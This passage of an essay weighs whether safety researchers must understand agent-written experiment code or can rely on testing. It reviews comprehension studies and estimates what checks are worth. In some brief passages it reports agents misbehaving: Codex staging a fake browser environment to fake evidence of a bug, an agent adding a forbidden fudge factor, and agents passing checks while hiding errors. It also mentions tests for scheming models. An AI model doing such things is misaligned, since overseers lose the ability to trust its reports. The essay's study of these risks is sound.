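Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. People could still learn while using AI, and the fastest approach saved only a few minutes.

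The 86% score is the average of only two people's scores. The paper's effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so that average has a standard error of about 15 points. The seven people who asked only about concepts wrote their own code, so they are poor evidence about reviewing. That leaves five people who had the assistant write code and also worked to understand it.

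Balepur and colleagues compared students by how they reviewed the agent's edits. If a student sent a new prompt without accepting or rejecting the last edits, the system accepted them automatically. The six students who let this happen at least once averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's 84%.

Asking for an explanation was not enough. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of the four prompting styles that Balepur and colleagues identified. The nine who described the change they wanted in technical terms, for example by naming the page element to update, averaged 74%. A person has to know something about the code to write a prompt like that, whereas an explanation is easy to skim.

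In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, students with higher comprehension were more active when using Copilot. They switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for students with lower comprehension. They also spent about twice as much of their time writing, and 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the other group. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to find faults if they had kept more of the assistant's lines or copied more of the task description into their prompts.

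These patterns agree fairly well, but they don't show that changing how someone uses AI would change how much they understand. People chose their own way of working, and those who already know more may find it easier to ask precise questions or follow an edit. In Balepur and colleagues' study, those who reviewed file by file had scored 71% on a web programming test beforehand, while the students with automatic acceptances had scored 60%. The pattern remained after adjustment for those scores, but motivation could still explain it. The cause can also run the other way, since someone may keep asking the AI for fixes because they are lost.

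A more basic flaw in Alakmeh and colleagues' grouping is that students' diagrams of the system helped determine their group and also counted towards their comprehension score, which almost guaranteed a gap between groups. They classed eight of their 21 students as "AI-steered", meaning that the AI did the understanding and planning as well as the coding, and these students averaged 0.36 on comprehension. Ten others, who understood the system and planned the change themselves but struggled to carry it out alone, averaged 0.76. Three of the eight "AI-steered" students had no access to AI during the task, so the label may describe weak programming skills as much as reliance on AI.

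A direct test would randomly assign some people to accept an agent's edits unread and others to explain each edit in a sentence before accepting it, with the same total time for both groups. None of these experiments did this. File-by-file review is still a sensible habit, because it takes little time and may also catch errors.

### How far the results apply to researchers

The tasks usually took under two hours and had little in common with research. People built small websites and games, wrote single methods or added a feature to a web application, and nobody trained or evaluated a model. The experimenters measured comprehension in the same session, so the results don't show what people would remember about the code months later.

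Most participants were students or early in their careers, but some had more experience. Anthropic describes the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment as mostly junior, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Only Martin-Lopez and colleagues report a separate group of researchers, and that group of eight is too small to show whether researchers differ from everyone else.

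Participants also had little reason to care about the code afterwards, whereas a researcher may have to defend a result in front of colleagues and build the next experiment on it. Oertel and colleagues cite memory experiments in which relying on an external aid made people remember less, but the harm almost disappeared when people knew a memory test was coming. Expecting to explain the code may help in the same way. It doesn't fully protect people, though, because Shen and Tamkin's participants knew they would take a quiz.

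The AI tools were weak by current standards, and it's unclear which way this biases the results. Oertel and colleagues gave their assistant the description of one task, a grade calculator, ten times with no other help, and its first answer was wrong every time. People may have learned something about the code by correcting mistakes like these. A current agent would probably finish most of these tasks from a single instruction, so people would have less reason to look at what it wrote. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further for this reason. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model may write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

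Agents can also write code that is harder to understand because it is longer. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users ended up with about 125 lines of JavaScript on average, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because they had completed more of the task. Agent users with shorter files understood their code better. This is only a correlation, but asking an agent for the shortest clear version is easy and gives the researcher less to check.

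Researchers need to understand what a result means and which assumptions it depends on, but none of the experiments measured this. To judge the 85% in the refusal experiment, for example, a researcher has to know which tokens the loss mask includes, which replies the average leaves out and how the scorer handles an error message. Being able to pick out their own plotting code from two similar versions would not help much.

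People seem to have some idea of how well they understand their code. In experiments by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher also did better on tests of it, so a researcher's doubt about how a scorer works is worth taking seriously. Confidence is less informative, because 18 of 33 participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment rated their understanding of self-written and generated code the same. Recognising a gap in understanding may not change behaviour. Balepur and colleagues' agent users recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

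### Reviewing code without having written any

Prior skill may matter as much as how someone uses AI. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who scored higher on a web programming test understood their code better, whether they used the agent or the chatbot. But those scores predicted website quality only in the chatbot group. With the agent, beginners submitted websites as good as those of stronger students but understood them less. A working program is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands it.

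Alakmeh and colleagues gave students a second, similar task, in which they had to add a login feature without AI or any other outside help. Only three of the 21 finished, all of whom the researchers had classed as self-sufficient. Of the five "AI-steered" students who had ChatGPT for the first task, four completed that task and none completed the second.

Years of experience are a poor measure of skill. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each extra point of self-rated programming ability on a five-point scale was associated with 37% less time per fault, but each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more. Experience also may not protect people when the material is new. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group had a lower average score at every level of coding experience.

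These results should worry anyone who has never written a training loop or a scorer unaided and now supervises an agent that writes both. An experienced researcher reviewing the agent's loss mask already knows roughly what it should contain, and may notice that the end-of-text token is missing. A newcomer can check that each line makes sense but has no expectations of their own to compare the code with. The code will usually run with or without such a mistake, so a successful run doesn't show them that it is correct.

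Nobody has tested a remedy on people who run machine learning experiments. A reasonable precaution is for a beginner to write a small version of each important part once without AI, such as a loss mask for two short conversations, a scorer for ten replies, and an average over a table that contains one failed request. The beginner will make mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin's explanation suggests that much of the learning comes from fixing them. Comparing the result with the agent's version shows which cases the beginner didn't think of, and perhaps some that the agent missed.

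A newcomer can also test their understanding before relying on a result. They close the file and write down what they expect the code to do with an empty reply, an overlong training example and a duplicate request. Then they run all three cases. A wrong prediction means they have misunderstood the code or found a bug, and either way they know which lines to read next.

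## Must researchers understand the code, or is testing its results enough?

A researcher who only half understands an agent's code can still get correct results from it if something else catches the errors. Some engineers have stopped reading AI-written code and rely on tests instead. Others think this is too risky for safety research. The two groups disagree partly about what kind of task writing experiment code is.

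### Is experiment code a crisp task?

In 2024 Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, divided research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats this distinction as a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, which they call hard to supervise.

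Leike's example of a crisp task was competitive programming, where an automatic checker marks each solution. Bowkis and colleagues add "writing code for an experiment", but that isn't quite the same, because nobody has a checker that can compare a measured refusal rate with the true one. Some parts of experiment code are crisp. For example, if the specification excludes prompts from the loss, printing the counted tokens shows whether the code does this. Other parts are fuzzy because the specification doesn't mention them, and two competent researchers may disagree about how to handle a request that timed out.

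Bowkis and colleagues accept that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls. Leike told a reader in the comments on *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he thinks most such calls don't matter much. Alizadeh and colleagues' reproductions partly support this view, because the agents' coefficients almost always differed from the published ones but usually had the same sign and significance. Some of the mismatches were probably plain mistakes, but the small choices still seem to change most numbers slightly and some conclusions completely.

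### The case for understanding the code

People who want safety researchers to understand their code argue that nobody can specify in advance everything a correct experiment needs. Halfway through, it may turn out that one category of request is ten times as common as another, or that a calculation loses precision on long inputs. A person writing the code runs into these problems and has to decide how the experiment should handle them. An agent may make that decision itself and carry on, so the researcher never learns there was one to make.

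In their view, repeated testing doesn't fill this gap. Each round removes only the errors that show up in something the researcher is watching, such as a failed test or an odd score, so other errors can survive every round. An agent that revises its code until the checks pass may even introduce more errors that the checks can't detect. The SpecBench benchmark compares how well agents do on tests they can check their work against and on hidden tests. In the worst tenth of cases, the difference grew by about 27 percentage points or more for every tenfold increase in code length, and extra rounds of searching for a solution generally didn't reduce it. Most failures on the hidden tests came from neglected edge cases and features that interfered with each other, and few came from deliberate cheating.

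Suppose agents are testing hundreds of ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and a bug in the scorer gives some methods scores that are too high. Those methods rise to the top of the ranking, and better ones drop out. The tests still pass because they check only that data flows through the program. Running more experiments doesn't help, since the same faulty scorer grades them all. Researchers rarely recheck results they expected, so they may also miss a bug that gives a low score to a good method they thought would fail.

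People who argue that researchers must understand the code want experts to read at least the most important parts, because the evidence about a trained model's behaviour comes from running that code. For the same reason, they want AI companies to measure whether their teams understand what they run. They put the burden of proof on anyone who would rely on automated checks instead. They don't claim that understanding is enough, because nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour from source code.

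Human review hasn't proved reliable at catching errors either. Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams missed most of the known errors, while the best AI checkers now find nearly all errors of some familiar kinds. The case for reading the code is stronger when it raises questions researchers hadn't thought to ask. Someone who reads that the code drops long examples learns that it had to handle them somehow, which a passing test would not reveal.

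### Testing without reading

Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* defends shipping code that no person has reviewed. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, which designed x86 processors and didn't review code by default. It had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. Roughly a fifth of the machines repeated old tests, and the rest generated new random ones. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and that software companies that rely on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

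The reasoning behind random testing is that a thousand different tests will find more bugs than the same test run a thousand times. Luu has also asked models to look for bugs directly, and says random testing usually finds more of them with fewer false alarms.

This is one engineer's account of one company, and Centaur differed from other companies in several ways at once. Luu thinks the dedicated test engineers probably mattered most, and estimates that testing took about 55% of all effort. A researcher who skips review and asks an agent for a few tests is doing something very different. Luu says that models write poor tests by default, and that even their random test generators miss basic cases unless a person directs them.

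A random test also needs a way to recognise a wrong answer. Centaur's engineers had one because an x86 chip has to run existing programs correctly. Luu reports often being told that the method won't work for some other kind of software, then trying it there and finding that it does. Experiment code also has rules that hold for any input. In the refusal experiment, valid and failed calls must add up to the number attempted. Reordering the replies must not change the refusal rate, one extra refusal must never lower it, and swapping the two models must swap the two bars. An agent could test these rules on thousands of random sets of replies, including empty and cut-off replies, and would probably catch quite a few of the silent errors in evaluation code.

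But a scorer that counts every timeout as a refusal can satisfy all four rules. Somebody has to add a fifth rule that timeouts don't count as refusals. That requires a good understanding of the experiment but almost none of the code, so researchers who rely on heavy testing need to understand the specification rather than the code.

Luu hasn't found a way to keep agents improving software without outside feedback, such as occasional human input, server logs or customers' support tickets, and researchers won't get support tickets about a wrong bar chart.

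Test results can also be fake. In mid-2025 Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug, and Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. Running the real program was enough to expose this, so the example is more a reason to be careful about trusting an agent's evidence than a reason to read its code.

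### Improving the agent's context instead

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said at a conference in June 2026 that he hadn't written a line of code by hand for about eight months, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny has also described how a team hands its coding over to agents in stages. In the later stages, people stop reviewing code and work on the specifications, background information and automatic checks instead. By the third stage, when there is a mistake, the team asks what the agent didn't know and how to tell it next time, rather than whether anyone read the code. Cherny places Anthropic at the third stage and himself at the fourth. He advises teams not to move on until the agent can verify its own work from end to end and they have reason to trust that process.

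Correcting the context is attractive because the correction applies to all later work. Once someone discovers that timeouts are inflating the refusal rate, they can add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions and a test that sends a fake timeout. This gives every later evaluation some protection, whereas a reviewer would have to notice the fault each time. But agents don't always follow such instructions. Nguyen's rules prohibited fudge factors, and the agent added one anyway.

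The process also depends on somebody discovering the first mistake. Users of Claude Code complain when it breaks. One independent engineer who stopped reviewing code in November 2025 has an agent search the logs of his live websites every day for signs of trouble. Most experiments have no users or live logs, so a team at Cherny's later stages would need to get that feedback from controls and planted errors. Adding more AI reviewers may not be enough. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that got something important wrong on very hard tasks, apparently because another AI's output had misled them.

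### Checking in proportion to use

Much research code answers a question that the researcher will drop within a week. Some empirical researchers therefore briefly check exploratory results for major mistakes, note the limitations, and verify the results fully only once other work depends on them.

This saves a lot of time, but it needs a definite trigger, such as "verify before a second experiment builds on this." Otherwise, a chart made for a quick look can end up in a slide, then in a proposal, without anyone deciding that it now matters. Also, if a bug makes a good training method look useless, no later work will depend on that result, so nobody will check it. Running a positive control before abandoning an idea takes little effort and helps guard against this.

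The check also takes more effort if researchers wait. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that grading an agent's work takes much less effort for an engineer who has just done the same task. A researcher who returns to an experiment after three months has to learn it again.

BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* is more radical. It advises people who are new to AI safety to let AI write all the code for a 30-hour project. It argues that they should practise research taste, which means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and learning from surprises. Research taste takes many attempts to develop, and time spent coding reduces how many they can make. BlueDot Impact agrees that learners need to know their code runs the experiment they intended, and tells them to ask the same model for a summary, then ask questions until they feel confident.

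The priorities are reasonable for such a short project, but the check is weak. A model that misread the instructions may repeat the mistake when it describes its code, and feeling confident is a poor sign that someone has checked well. Bugs can also undermine the skill the project is supposed to teach, because a learner who is surprised by results from a broken scorer will draw the wrong lesson about how models behave. Testing the scorer for half an hour on replies whose correct marks are known would fit easily into 30 hours. Learners will probably also understand the code less well than if they had written it, as most of the experiments on comprehension suggest. BlueDot Impact accepts that there is a time for learning to write code, but not during a sprint.

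### When later work can't correct the mistake

Researchers can safely leave a check until later only if it would still catch an error before the error does damage. Bowkis and colleagues think this is true in most fields, because later research or real-world events expose mistakes that one experiment missed. They argue that alignment research can't safely rely on this process. Its experiments feed into an overall assessment of whether the next model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy the model, and the harm it does could be the first sign of the error.

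They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model being tested.

The argument applies only partly to experiment code. Researchers can find most code bugs safely, for example by running the evaluation on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. They can't safely test whether a good score means that a powerful model will behave well once deployed, and they can't learn this by reading the code either. The argument matters for code mainly because a missed bug may do far more harm than it would elsewhere.

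A bug in shared code is especially dangerous because it can affect every experiment that uses the code. If ten experiments each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same scorer, and it has a 10% chance of a fault serious enough to make them all wrong, that chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about papers that share an assumption. Someone who counts ten such results as independent evidence will be much too confident.

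Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Claude Code already writes almost all research code, and he suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. In the comments, he says he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, and so to notice errors the models share. But he says his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them. Replication helps most when a new agent rebuilds the evaluation from its description.

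### What a check is worth

Researchers can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much checking an experiment is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious bug, which would waste 200 hours of later work. A five-hour check that finds 70% of such bugs saves 0.10 × 0.70 × 200 = 14 hours on average, or nine after subtracting the time it takes. At these rates, the check saves more time than it takes if more than about 71 hours of later work depend on the result.

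The table compares this check with a half-hour look at the data and outputs, which is assumed to find 40% of serious bugs.

| Hours of work that a bug would waste | Net hours saved by the half-hour look | Net hours saved by the five-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | −3.6 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 79.5 | 135 |

These figures support brief checks for exploratory work. They depend heavily on what share of bugs each check finds. If five hours of reading found only 22% of serious bugs, about the share that Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams found, it would save 4.4 hours on average, less than the reading took, even with 200 hours at stake.

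Now suppose the result could support a decision to deploy a model, and a wrong result has a 1% chance of leading to a deployment that does as much harm as losing a million hours of work. The expected loss from the bug is then 0.10 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 hours. The five-hour check removes 700 of them, and the remaining 300 justify further checks. A 40-hour independent reimplementation that finds half of the remaining bugs would reduce the expected loss by another 150 hours, compared with only three hours in the ordinary experiment.

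The million hours is an invented figure, and some harms can't be converted into hours. A company might instead set a limit on the chance that a serious bug remains. Lowering that chance from 10% to below 0.1% takes four checks that each find 70% of bugs, if their misses are unrelated (0.10 × 0.3⁴ is about 0.08%). But if one bug in ten is invisible to every check of that kind, the chance can't fall below 1% however many the company runs. This is probably the best reason to have someone understand the code behind a high-stakes result. Reading the code can help even if it finds fewer bugs than testing, as long as it finds some that the tests can't.

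A bug that makes a dangerous model look safe may be harder to catch than one that makes a safe model look dangerous, because the company may never investigate a reassuring result. If a model looks dangerous, the company will probably delay and investigate, and may find the bug.

### Disagreements about facts and about costs

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could plant errors in real machine learning projects, then give some people five hours to read the code and others five hours to run controls and random tests. That would show which method finds more errors and whether the two miss the same ones. Researchers could also study how often unwritten choices change a conclusion and how long wrong results usually survive before later work exposes them.

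Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers, because people are worried about different losses. Much of the software that Luu writes about can be fixed after release, and BlueDot Impact's learners risk part of a 30-hour project. People who insist on understanding the code are thinking of a model that does serious harm before anyone finds the mistake. The burden of proof also depends on the possible loss. It makes sense to trust tests until they fail if a failure would do little harm, but otherwise to demand evidence first.

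Requiring people to understand all the code would slow safety research. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Some who favour the requirement welcome the delay, because it would hold AI development to a pace that people can follow. It would do so only if the teams making models more capable followed the requirement too. If only safety teams followed it, they would fall further behind, and Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) treats the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research as a key question for AI safety.
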